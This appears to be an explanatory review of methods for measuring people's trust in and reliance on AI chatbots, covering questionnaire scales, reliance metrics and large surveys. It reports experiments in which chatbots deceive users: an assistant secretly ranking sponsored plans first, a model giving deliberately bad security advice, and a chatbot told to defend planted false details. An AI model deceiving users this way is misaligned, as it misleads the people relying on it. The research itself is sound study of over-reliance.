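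Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of items whose ratings are correlated. If people who call a chatbot reliable also tend to call it dependable, one underlying variable, or factor, may explain both answers. An item's loading is the strength of its link to the factor. In an exploratory analysis, researchers use the data to decide how many factors there are. In a confirmatory analysis, they fix the structure in advance and test how well it fits, ideally with new respondents. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, which should be at least about 0.95, and the RMSEA, which should be below about 0.06. Factor analysis can only group the items in the questionnaire, so a scale with no items about privacy cannot produce a privacy factor.

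Internal consistency is the extent to which the items agree with each other. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of them. Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.92, which most researchers would call excellent. But a high alpha does not show that a scale measures only one thing. Suppose seven items correlate with each other at 0.7, and so do the other five, but the correlation between the two groups is only 0.4. Alpha is still 0.93.

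A scale has convergent validity if its scores correlate with measures of related things, such as a general tendency to trust machines. It has measurement invariance if a score means the same in different groups. If people in one country tick "strongly agree" more readily than equally trusting people elsewhere, comparing averages will show a difference in trust that does not exist. Researchers check in turn whether the groups share the same factors, loadings and intercepts. If they do, people with equal trust give an item equal ratings on average, whichever group they belong to.

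### The Jian scale

The scale researchers most often use to measure trust in AI is older than today's chatbots. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) published *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* as a US Air Force report, and a journal version followed in 2000. Five of the scale's 12 items express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and the other seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable".

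Jian and colleagues started with words that people associate with trust and sorted them into clusters. The finished scale consists of statements, but expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales note that Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements. The reviewers also found it unclear whether anyone had tested the statements.

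*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested trust questionnaires on 270 Americans, who read short descriptions of AI systems, including a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans. Average trust in the assistant was 3.38 out of 7 when its last recommendation had left the user with poor reception and too little data for six months, and 5.03 when the user was happy with the plan. A second study, also with 270 people, varied the assistant's integrity. Average trust was 2.83 when it had put sponsored plans first without saying so, and 5.09 when it had ranked plans on quality. Scores often correlated with a general tendency to trust machines, but rarely with a tendency to trust people.

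The weakest item was "I am familiar with the system", which correlated with the rest of the scale at only 0.33 to 0.39. This makes sense, since someone can know a chatbot well and distrust it for that reason.

Twelve items are too many to ask repeatedly during a conversation, so McGrath and colleagues made a short form, the S-TIAS, from three of the best-performing items: "I am confident in", "I can trust" and "is reliable", each applied to the AI assistant. In two further studies, it separated good assistants from bad ones at least as sharply as the full scale. None of the three items mentions integrity, yet scores were still lower when the assistant had favoured sponsors (2.92 against 5.30). People apparently call a system less reliable once they learn that it has misled them. The short form also predicted whether people said they would follow the assistant's recommendation, but they reported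 this in the same way, on a questionnaire moments later.

Many published scores come from altered versions of the Jian scale. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the questionnaires they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". They add that researchers rarely check whether the altered scale still works, even though what a technology is called affects how people judge it.

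### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single continuum. Researchers therefore usually reverse the scores for the five negative items, so that a 7 for "deceptive" becomes a 1, and average all 12.

Their evidence was a correlation of about −0.95 between trust and distrust, but it came from ratings of how closely words relate to each idea, not from people's attitudes towards a machine. Although few words suggest both trust and distrust, a person can easily feel both towards a chatbot, such as by trusting it to write a poem but distrusting its scientific references.

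Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale in a preregistered experiment with 1,485 people in the US. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and rated the AI after each. For each participant, one system worked well and the other failed. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown.

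A single factor fitted the ratings poorly (CFI 0.887, RMSEA 0.157). Separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better (CFI 0.952, RMSEA 0.103), although the RMSEA was still above the researchers' target of 0.06. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70. This overstates how opposed they are, because it combines ratings of good and bad systems, and the bad ones both lowered trust and raised distrust. The averages and spreads that Scharowski and colleagues report for each video imply a correlation of roughly −0.5 among people who watched the same one.

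Spain and colleagues had already found two factors in 2008, according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers measure trust. McGrath and colleagues also found two. Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against using a single score, but McGrath and colleagues consider one acceptable because the full scale has high internal consistency (an alpha of 0.94). That argument is weak, since a scale made up of two distinct groups of items can have the same alpha.

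A better objection to the two-factor view is that every distrust item in the Jian scale is negative and every trust item is positive, so the two factors may only reflect how people respond to negative statements. Some people overlook the negative wording, and some agree with almost anything. Both teams acknowledge this possibility. Scharowski and colleagues reply that trust and distrust also relate differently to emotion. Trust correlated with positive feelings at 0.41 and distrust at only −0.17, but the two figures would have been equal in size if trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single scale. This is some evidence for two factors, though a habit of giving negative statements high ratings could produce some of the same pattern. A cleaner test would include distrust items without negative wording, such as "It is wise to double-check this system".

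The choice affects how to read older studies. Suppose two people fill in the Jian scale. One has used a chatbot for a year, values it but is wary of it, and gives every item a 6. The other has barely used it, has no strong view either way, and gives every item a 2. With the negative items reversed, their averages are 4.3 and 3.7, both close to the midpoint, so a reader would conclude that both have moderate trust in the chatbot.

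Despite this problem, large differences between good and bad systems should still show up in a combined score, because trust and distrust both changed strongly in Scharowski and colleagues' experiment. Small differences and null results are harder to interpret. If a warning made users warier of a chatbot but did not reduce their confidence in what it does well, the combined score would show only a modest loss of trust, hiding much of what the European Commission hopes its disclosure rule will achieve. Reporting two scores is safer whichever theory is right, because readers can combine them later but cannot recover them from a published average.

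### Scales written for language models

De Duro, Veltri and colleagues developed the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI) in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* (2025). They started from management researcher Daniel McAllister's distinction between affective trust, which rests on emotional bonds, and cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of competence.

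Before surveying people, the researchers had GPT-4 answer eight draft items 800 times while playing different Americans, a step they called "LLM-simulated validity". The method is quick but partly circular. The instructions gave each character an age, sex, education, income and level of trust in language models. One character was a 22-year-old woman who did not trust them at all. Some of the agreement between items therefore came from the instructions.

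They then surveyed 1,000 people in the US, of whom only 521 had ever used a language model. They used the answers of 260 of these users to explore the factors and those of the other 261 to test the result. The final version has six items in two factors, "closeness" and "reliance", which here means believing that the models are dependable, not following their output. The fit was excellent, with a CFI of 0.995, but the two factors correlated at 0.94, so they are barely distinguishable. De Duro and colleagues kept them separate mainly for theoretical reasons and because the factors relate slightly differently to other traits, such as cognitive flexibility.

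One of the reliance items is "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". People who scored high on the other items tended to agree with it, and De Duro and colleagues suspect that they responded only to the opening clause. They may be right, but a user who trusts a model and still checks its work could agree with the whole sentence, so we can't tell from a high score which half they meant. De Duro and colleagues also dropped an item about working "without hallucinations" (confident falsehoods) because it was equally related to both factors. None of the remaining items is directly about whether the answers are true.

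*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), presents the Human-AI Trust Scale (HAITS), which is based on larger samples. They collected 72 items, 63 of them from older scales, and cut them to 22 using a survey of 1,546 people in China and the US. A second survey, of 1,426 people, confirmed four factors: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk.

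Sun and colleagues interpret perceived risk as distrust. Its items formed a separate factor from trust, which they take as evidence that distrust is not the opposite of trust. However, four of the five perceived-risk items come almost word for word from the negative half of the Jian scale, so this result is not independent of the earlier findings. When they sorted respondents into profiles, only 3.7% combined strong trust with a strong sense of risk, while 53.7% combined high trust with low perceived risk. A single scale from distrust to trust would therefore describe most people in this sample reasonably well.

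HAITS scores can be compared between men and women, but invariance held only partly between China and the US. The factors and loadings matched, but some of the intercepts did not. A plain comparison of national averages would therefore mix differences in trust with differences in how people answer, although a statistical model can allow for the items whose intercepts differ.

### How many kinds of trust are there?

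Mayer and colleagues' three dimensions, ability, benevolence and integrity, often do not appear as separate factors when people rate AI. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) tested an 11-item scale based on these dimensions. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so the researchers merged them. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026), the two integrity items mostly grouped with competence. In *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (2025), six aspects of trust all loaded on a single factor.

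People may not distinguish a chatbot's honesty from its goodwill, which would be reasonable if they think it has neither. But the number of factors also depends on which items the questionnaire includes. TILLMI, for example, has no distrust factor because it has no items about distrust.

For the same reason, these scales provide little evidence of whether users care about the properties in official definitions of trustworthy AI. Lai and colleagues interviewed 68 students and teachers at a Chinese high school, many of whom raised privacy, copyright and accountability. The researchers classed these as conditions surrounding trust and left them out of the scale. That is a defensible way to define trust, but it means that a high score is not evidence of accountability, which NIST and the EU's expert group both require.

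### Three scales side by side

| Subject | Jian scale | TILLMI | HAITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | "The system is reliable" | LLMs will not make my job harder through "careless work" | "The AI is reliable" |
| Motives | "The system has integrity" | LLMs will respond "constructively and caringly" to my worries | "My needs and desires are very important to AI" |
| Suspicion | "The system is deceptive" | No item | "The AI is deceptive" |
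| Attachment | No item | I would feel "a sense of dismay" if I were cut off | "AI is my close friend" |
| Habits and experience | "I am familiar with the system" | "I invest plenty of time developing and improving my prompts" | "I like using AI for chatting to relax" |

A programmer who pastes a chatbot's code straight into a product but has no feelings about the chatbot would score high on the Jian scale and low on TILLMI's closeness items. A lonely user who chats with it every evening, but would never ask it a factual question, might show the opposite pattern. If a researcher adds up all the items, affection inflates the lonely user's trust score. Overall HAITS scores correlated at 0.38 with how addicted to AI people said they felt, which would be unexpected if the scale measured only justified confidence.

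Emotional items can also make reasoning about trust circular. Anyone who agrees that their needs are "very important to AI" is anthropomorphising a machine by attributing concern to it. If a researcher gives a chatbot a warmer voice and then finds higher "trust" on a scale with many such items, the result may only show that people noticed the warmth.

Some of the benevolence items in HAITS come from scales for trust between people and don't fit chatbots well. For one item, respondents rate whether the AI would avoid criticising them in front of others. Nobody else is present in a private chat, so respondents can agree without believing the AI is kind. For another, they rate whether the AI would keep what they tell it confidential, which depends largely on how the company handles data.

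TILLMI has a similar problem with people who have never used a language model. They averaged 7.42 on a scale that runs from 6 to 30, against 14.55 for users. De Duro and colleagues take this as lower trust, but part of the gap comes from the wording, because the items about spending time improving prompts and missing conversations with a model assume that the respondent has used one.

Lai and colleagues' scale has a different fault. Three of its ten items begin "I would trust generative AI tools more if" and then give a condition, such as the tools providing sources. People who distrust chatbots can agree with these items as easily as people who trust chatbots. Lai and colleagues see the items as capturing people's reasons for trusting, and the interviews support this, since many participants looked for sources before accepting an answer. But the items count for a third of the overall score,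 so a sceptic who rates the other two parts at 2 and these items at 5 gets the same overall score, 3, as an enthusiast who rates the other parts at 4 and these items at 1. With the other two parts held constant, people who agreed more with the conditional items used AI less often.

### Trust in what, and for which task?

A user who rates the statement "the system is dependable" has to average over everything they have used the chatbot for, and perhaps factor in their opinion of the company. One of Lai and colleagues' interviewees distrusted generative AI in general because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission, which is a complaint about the developers' conduct rather than the quality of the output.

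Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by specifying what people are asked to trust. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants completed the S-TIAS twice, once for an AI tool's answers and once for the accompanying supporting information. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, describes a 19-item scale whose separate subscales include trust, competence and the developers' intentions.

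A single question does not allow this separation. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate their overall trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5, and also to rate their trust in it for particular tasks. The average overall rating was a little above 3. Trust was highest for coding and summarising, and among the lowest for generating citations. One student they interviewed trusted ChatGPT with grammar but not with references, because he had looked some up and found that they did not exist. An overall rating of 3 from him would not show that difference. Polls that ask only whether people "trust AI" have the same weakness, and also leave unclear which AI respondents mean. Researchers also cannot calculate internal consistency from a single item.

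A longer questionnaire does not solve the problem if its items stay general. Scharowski and colleagues showed that scores on the Jian scale differ between a chatbot that gets easy facts right and one that gets them wrong. But each chatbot in their videos did only one kind of task, so the experiment could not show how people answer the item "The AI is dependable" when the same chatbot is good at one thing and bad at another.

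Most scales don't indicate how much trust would be appropriate. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a 12-item scale with 153 Chinese middle-school students. One item is about being able to depend on a chatbot "completely", and another is about whether using one could have negative consequences. A well-informed user would disagree with the first and agree with the second, and so score as less trusting than a naive user.

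One older approach comes closer to measuring calibration. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a scale on which people estimate the percentage of the time that a robot will meet a given criterion. The same approach could work for chatbots. If someone thinks a chatbot's legal citations are correct 90% of the time and the true figure is 60%, they have overestimated its accuracy by 30 percentage points. An average trust rating of 5.2 out of 7 cannot be compared with an error rate in this way.

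## How is trust inferred from what people do?

Researchers infer trust from actions such as following advice, checking an answer and putting money at risk. Behaviour is easier to compare with a system's error rate than a trust rating is, because researchers can count how often a user accepted a wrong answer.

Many of these measures come from research on how people take advice from each other. In the judge-advisor design, a person answers a question, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. Researchers attribute any change to the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI advice, 20 of which used this kind of sequence.

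### Moving towards the advice

When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a town has 40 restaurants, a chatbot says 80, and they settle on 60. They have moved 20 of the 40 steps towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had ignored the chatbot, 1 if they had adopted its figure, and −0.5 if they had moved away from it to 20. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give 2 for the first case.)

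The formula is undefined when the advice matches the initial guess, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. For example, someone who guesses 79, hears 80 and ends on 82 gets a weight of 3. An average can also hide different habits. A person who always moves halfway towards the advice and a person who adopts it fully half the time and ignores it otherwise both average 0.5.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that results also depend on how researchers combine several rounds. Suppose a person revises an estimate from 40 to 50 after receiving advice of 50, then revises another from 100 to 120 after receiving advice of 200. The weights on advice are 1.0 and 0.2, which average 0.6. Fitting a single weight to both rounds by least squares gives 0.21, because the round with the larger gap between the initial estimate and the advice counts for more.

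When people choose between options, the simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. If a user and a chatbot initially agree on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the user switches on 31 of the other 40, the acceptance rate is 91% and the switching rate is 77.5%. A user who never switched would still have an acceptance rate of 60%, without having relied on the chatbot. But researchers can calculate a switching rate only if they know what the person thought before seeing the advice.

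### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Neither rate shows whether the user was wise to follow the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore split the disagreements by who was right, and calculated two rates:

relative AI reliance = times the user adopted correct advice / times the user was initially wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = times the user kept a correct answer / times the user was initially right and the AI wrong

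Suppose the AI is right in 30 of the same 40 disagreements and the user is right in the other 10. Users A and B each switch 31 times.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (30 cases) | 24 | 30 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (10 cases) | 7 | 1 |
| Switching rate | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Correct final answers | 27 | 39 |

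The two users have the same switching rate, but B gets nearly everything right. A would have done better by adopting all of the AI's answers, which would have given 30 correct.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the user and the AI start with the same answer, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on themselves. Older measures often include these cases, and count them as over-reliance if the shared answer is wrong and the user keeps it. The over-reliance rate also depends on the denominator. User A accepted bad advice in seven of the ten cases where it was offered, a rate of 70%. Raees and Papangelis divide by all 40 disagreements instead, which gives 17.5%. Readers comparing over-reliance across papers have to check which definition each paper uses.

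The two rates can also mislead when read separately. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time by design. Among those who saw the advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%. This group therefore gave up 28.1% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, switching almost as often as when it was right. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whether the advice was right or wrong. Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI, and switched in 38.9% of the cases where it was right and 30.6% of those where it was wrong, a wider but still modest gap.

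A design change can also make people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to keep their own correct answers. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples adopted more correct advice than people who saw explanations without them, but were worse at keeping their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. Whether the examples are worth including depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

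Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers another way to combine the figures. Here the "signal" is correct advice. The hit rate, H, is how often a person switches when the AI is right, and the false-alarm rate, F, is how often they switch when it is wrong. Two quantities follow:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

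The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how well a person separates good advice from bad. Bias measures their general tendency to accept or reject advice, and a negative value means they tend to accept it. User B's hit rate of 1.0 would make z infinite, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to each count of hits or false alarms and 1 to each total. With that correction, A has a sensitivity of 0.3 and B of 3.2, so B is much better at telling when the AI is wrong. Their biases are similar, at −0.6 and −0.5. These estimates are rough because each false-alarm rate comes from only ten cases. The formulas also assume that the evidence for good and bad advice is normally distributed with equal spread.

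In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. In signal detection terms, that pattern fits a shift in bias (accepting more advice overall) better than a gain in sensitivity (telling right advice from wrong). Accepting more advice raises the overall score whenever the AI is right more often than not, so a higher score is often misread as better judgement.

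### The cost of misjudging advice

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that calling every accepted error over-reliance leads to contradictions. On the 40 disagreements, for example, User A would have scored 10 alone, the AI scored 30, and A with the AI's help scored 27. A did worse than the AI, so A seems to have relied on it too little. But A accepted wrong advice seven times and rejected right advice only six times, which suggests that A relied on it too much.

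Guo and colleagues resolve this by treating reliance as a probability. A person's reliance level is how likely they are to choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. For both A and B, this is 0.775. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the recommendation with the better expected result. If the information reveals every error, this decision-maker follows the AI in 30 of the 40 cases, a level of 0.75, so A and B both over-rely slightly.

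The next step is to work out what each failing costs:

- Always following the better of the two recommenders, here the AI, gives 30 correct answers. This is the baseline.
- The ideal decision-maker gets all 40 right, so combining the person's judgement with the AI's can add at most 10.
- An ideal decision-maker who had to switch 31 times, as A and B did, would get 39 right.
- The reliance loss is the cost of switching too often or too rarely. For both users it is (40 − 39)/10, or 0.1.
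- The discrimination loss is the cost of switching in the wrong cases. It is (39 − 39)/10, or 0, for B and (39 − 27)/10, or 1.2, for A.

Telling A to trust the AI a little less would therefore hardly help. A needs a way to tell which answers are wrong.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their results only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's earlier experiment with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI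 alone. Such an experiment can't show much about how well people combine their own judgement with an AI's.

The method's weak point is its ideal decision-maker, who could score 40 out of 40 only if every AI error were recognisable from the information available. Some errors look exactly like correct answers. When every question is a unique piece of text, researchers cannot observe how often such errors occur, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound. The method also requires each person's own answer, the correct answer and a payoff for every outcome. This is feasible for exam questions, but for a chatbot's advice about a medicine, someone first has to decide how much worse a dangerous dose is than an unnecessary call to a pharmacist.

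### Checking answers and risking money

Someone who trusts an answer has less reason to check it, so researchers can infer trust from how often people check. The checking rate is the number of answers a person verifies divided by the number they could have verified. A user who opens the sources for 6 of 20 answers with links has a rate of 0.3. To detect checking, researchers can count clicks, searches or follow-up questions.

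It is hard to choose the right denominator for the rate at which users check answers, because some conversations contain nothing that needs checking. *WildClaims* (2025) estimates that between 18% and 51% of a sample of real ChatGPT conversations contain factual claims that need checking. If a user checks something in 10% of their conversations, and only where it is needed, they check more than half of the conversations that need it by the lower estimate and about a fifth by the higher one.

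Some evidence suggests that checking and trust are related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. But a person may skip a check because they already know the answer or because a mistake wouldn't matter, and a careful nurse may check every dose while expecting the chatbot to be right. Checking also doesn't guarantee that people find the truth. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which studied people who had both a chatbot and a search engine, warns that confirmation bias can distort their searches.

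Economists measure trust with money. In the standard trust game, a player receives 10 coins, for example, and may send some to a partner. The experimenter triples whatever the player sends, and the partner decides how much to return. The trust score is the share of coins the player sends, so a player who sends 6 of the 10 scores 0.6. In a similar study by Mou, Ye and Ma, students in Shanghai invested virtual coins through a chatbot adviser.

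The amount sent also depends on how much a person likes to gamble. Researchers can partly correct for this by offering the same player a lottery with the same odds and comparing the two stakes. Generosity also affects the amount when people play each other, though it is hard to say what generosity towards a chatbot would mean, since a chatbot has no use for money. An investment game puts something at risk, which most definitions of trust require, but it is weak evidence of whether the same person would believe a chatbot's account of a court ruling.

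### Relying without trusting

All these measures record behaviour, but people can rely on a system without trusting it. Their reasons may include saving time, reducing their workload, avoiding risks and finding out what the system can do, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025).

Experiments can create such reasons by accident. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) had 15 people configure the security settings of a Windows computer while chatting freely with a chatbot. For the last two of five tasks, the researchers secretly swapped in a model trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or running several antivirus programs at once. The computer's logs showed that eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed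 some of it.

This is unusually direct evidence of reliance, since the researchers saw what people did to the computer instead of depending on self-reports. It is weaker evidence of trust, because participants were told to complete tasks "based on the advice of the AI chatbot" and had no internet access to look anything up. Some may have followed the instructions while doubting the result, as the paper's title suggests.

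However, a lack of alternatives does not fully explain reliance in general. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* relied on the chatbot even though they could also search the web. Their reliance varied from person to person and did not depend on the AI's accuracy.

Researchers can also underestimate trust when few users switch to the chatbot's answer. A user who trusts the chatbot may already agree with it, and an expert who thinks highly of it may still be more confident in their own answer. Asking people how sure they are before and after the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did, can help separate these explanations from distrust, but it relies on a questionnaire again.

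### Measuring reliance in free conversation

Most of these measures assume that a person starts with an answer, receives a different one, and chooses between them. Few people use a chatbot this way. Someone who asks whether to leave their job may have no initial answer, the chatbot may argue both sides, and there is no answer key. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to classify a user who accepts a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation. They also point out that a chatbot can influence how a person frames a problem without making a suggestion the person could accept or reject.

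Researchers could ask for an initial answer anyway, but people who have committed to one may treat the advice differently. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues describe, some participants saw the AI's prediction of whether a defendant would be re-arrested only after making their own, and others saw it from the start. The two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy. This is mildly reassuring, but Guo and colleagues' reanalysis casts doubt on how similar the groups were, and predicting re-arrest is a far more clear-cut task than those in most chats.

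Researchers can measure over-reliance without an initial answer by planting errors and counting how many remain in the participant's work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people three tasks: ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. They put 11 false details about the article and 20 about the trip in the chatbot's instructions, and told it to defend them if challenged. For these two tasks, over-reliance was the number of planted errors in the participant's final text divided by the number planted, so a summary that kept 4 of the 11 would score 0.36.

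Liu and colleagues also recorded clicks, scrolling and typing to look for signs of over-reliance while people worked. In trip planning, people who over-relied heavily typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied less copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the pasted text. In the other tasks, people who kept fewer errors tended to read the task carefully first or work more independently after consulting the chatbot. If these patterns hold elsewhere, a chatbot's provider could detect over-reliance without knowing the right answer. However, they are so far only correlations from a small sample, and copying a paragraph is sensible if it is correct.

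The score counts only the bad advice that participants accepted, so someone who rejected everything the chatbot said, including good advice, would get a perfect score. A very short summary will also contain few errors because it contains few details. Participants had only 15 minutes for tasks designed to be hard to finish without the chatbot, so time pressure may explain some of the copying.

When a decision has no correct answer, researchers can compare groups instead. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. The group without advice shows what people would have done anyway, so participants don't have to state an initial answer before getting advice. Donations did not differ between the groups, even though participants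 rated the chatbot more trustworthy than the human adviser. However, this comparison shows only average effects, so it could miss a chatbot's influence if some people gave more and others gave less because of it.

When people write with a chatbot's help, researchers can look for its influence in the text. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, usually divided by the length of the longer text. If a chatbot writes "The museum opens at nine" and the user submits "The museum opens at ten", one word in five has changed, so the distance is 0.2. This low distance would indicate that the user relied heavily on the chatbot, even though they corrected the only detail that mattered.

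Texts on the same subject also resemble each other without any copying. To account for this, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) compared the advice people wrote about a dilemma with the chatbot's messages from their own conversation, and with its messages from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The dilemma strongly shaped what people wrote, but they also used language from their own chatbot. A plain similarity score would not have separated these two effects. However, people can borrow a chatbot's phrases without accepting its judgement.

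*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies which of several AI advisers people choose on personal and moral questions when the advisers differ in their recommendations and in the values behind them. This method does not require a correct answer, but preferring one adviser to another does not show that the person would trust either.

The studies above are all experiments. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) instead examined ordinary use through 489,283 chatbot replies, each paired with the user's next message. A language model sorted the messages. In about 369,000 cases, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked. In 28.7% of those, the user asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer. In the other 71.3%, the user continued without visible objection.

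People did not necessarily trust 71.3% of the answers, because the logs do not record clicks on sources or searches elsewhere. A user who looked up an answer, found it correct and carried on counts as accepting it. A user who asks "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although the reply comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how many such messages the model had missed. The conversations also came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection, and these people may differ from other users.

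Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its results instead, which may take days or weeks to appear. They would call it over-reliance when someone relies on a chatbot and does not get the outcome they wanted. This works better than an answer key for career or relationship advice, but it does not distinguish bad judgement from bad luck, since a person can follow excellent interview advice and still not get the job. Researchers must also find out what happened after the chat. Luettgau and colleagues, whose work *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises, did this for 20-minute conversations about subjects such as health, careers and relationships, but the evidence that participants followed the chatbot's advice was again self-reported.

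## Do people act on the trust they report?

More people use AI than say they are willing to trust it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Each country had just over 1,000 respondents, who in most countries matched the adult population in age, gender and region. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the research, which a team at the University of Melbourne carried out independently.

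The team asked "How willing are you to trust AI", either in general or in a particular application, and offered seven answers from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". Overall, 46% were willing to some degree, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Yet 66% said they intentionally used AI regularly.

The contrast between reported trust and use is smaller than it looks. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reported that more than half of people were unwilling to trust AI, but that figure includes the 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling. "Regular" use includes use every few months. Someone who uses a chatbot four times a year and is neutral about trusting it would therefore count as both a regular user and unwilling to trust AI.

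At least 20% of respondents use AI without being willing to trust it, because the 66% who use it and the 54% who are not willing to trust it add up to 120%. The true figure could be as high as 54%.

Even so, people who trusted AI more also tended to use it more. The correlation between trust and use was 0.48, so differences in trust statistically account for about 23% of the variation in use (0.48 squared). Because the same questionnaire measured both, people who tend to give positive answers may have inflated the correlation. Countries show a similar pattern. Nigeria, India, Egypt, China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had both the highest trust and the highest use.

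Over time, however, trust and use moved in opposite directions. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in late 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% by the 2024 survey, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. Gillespie and colleagues think people learned about AI's limitations by using it. Many respondents may also have had different technology in mind in 2022, because that survey took place just before the release of ChatGPT.

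### Trust in AI and trust in an answer

In February 2026, 49% of US adults said they used chatbots and 24% said they used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. But 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. Adults under 30 used AI more than older adults but were more pessimistic about its impact, with 48% expecting it to be negative.

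These responses are consistent, because someone can find a chatbot's answers useful and still worry about what AI will do to jobs or privacy. Pew also asked whether chatbots helped or hurt how informed people were, which is closer to measuring trust in the answers. Of all adults, 28% said chatbots helped and 5% said they hurt. Only 49% of adults used chatbots, so these figures equal about 57% and 10% of users. Users therefore seem to think much better of what chatbots tell them than the public does of AI's effect on society.

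Gillespie and colleagues found a similar difference in how people viewed AI's performance and its wider effects. Across the 47 countries, 65% of people believed AI systems could give accurate output and a helpful service, but 52% considered them safe, secure and ethically sound. In Finland, where people rated AI's trustworthiness very low, half thought it provided a helpful service and a third thought it was safe and secure to use.

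The survey's measure of trust also covered both relying on AI's output and sharing information with it. A person who follows a chatbot's cooking advice but would never show it a medical record could score near the middle of the scale. The overall figure of 46% combines several applications, including AI in human resources, which a job applicant may have no choice about. Willingness to trust was 44% for generative AI, the category that includes chatbots, and highest for healthcare AI, at 52%.

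### Do people check the answers?

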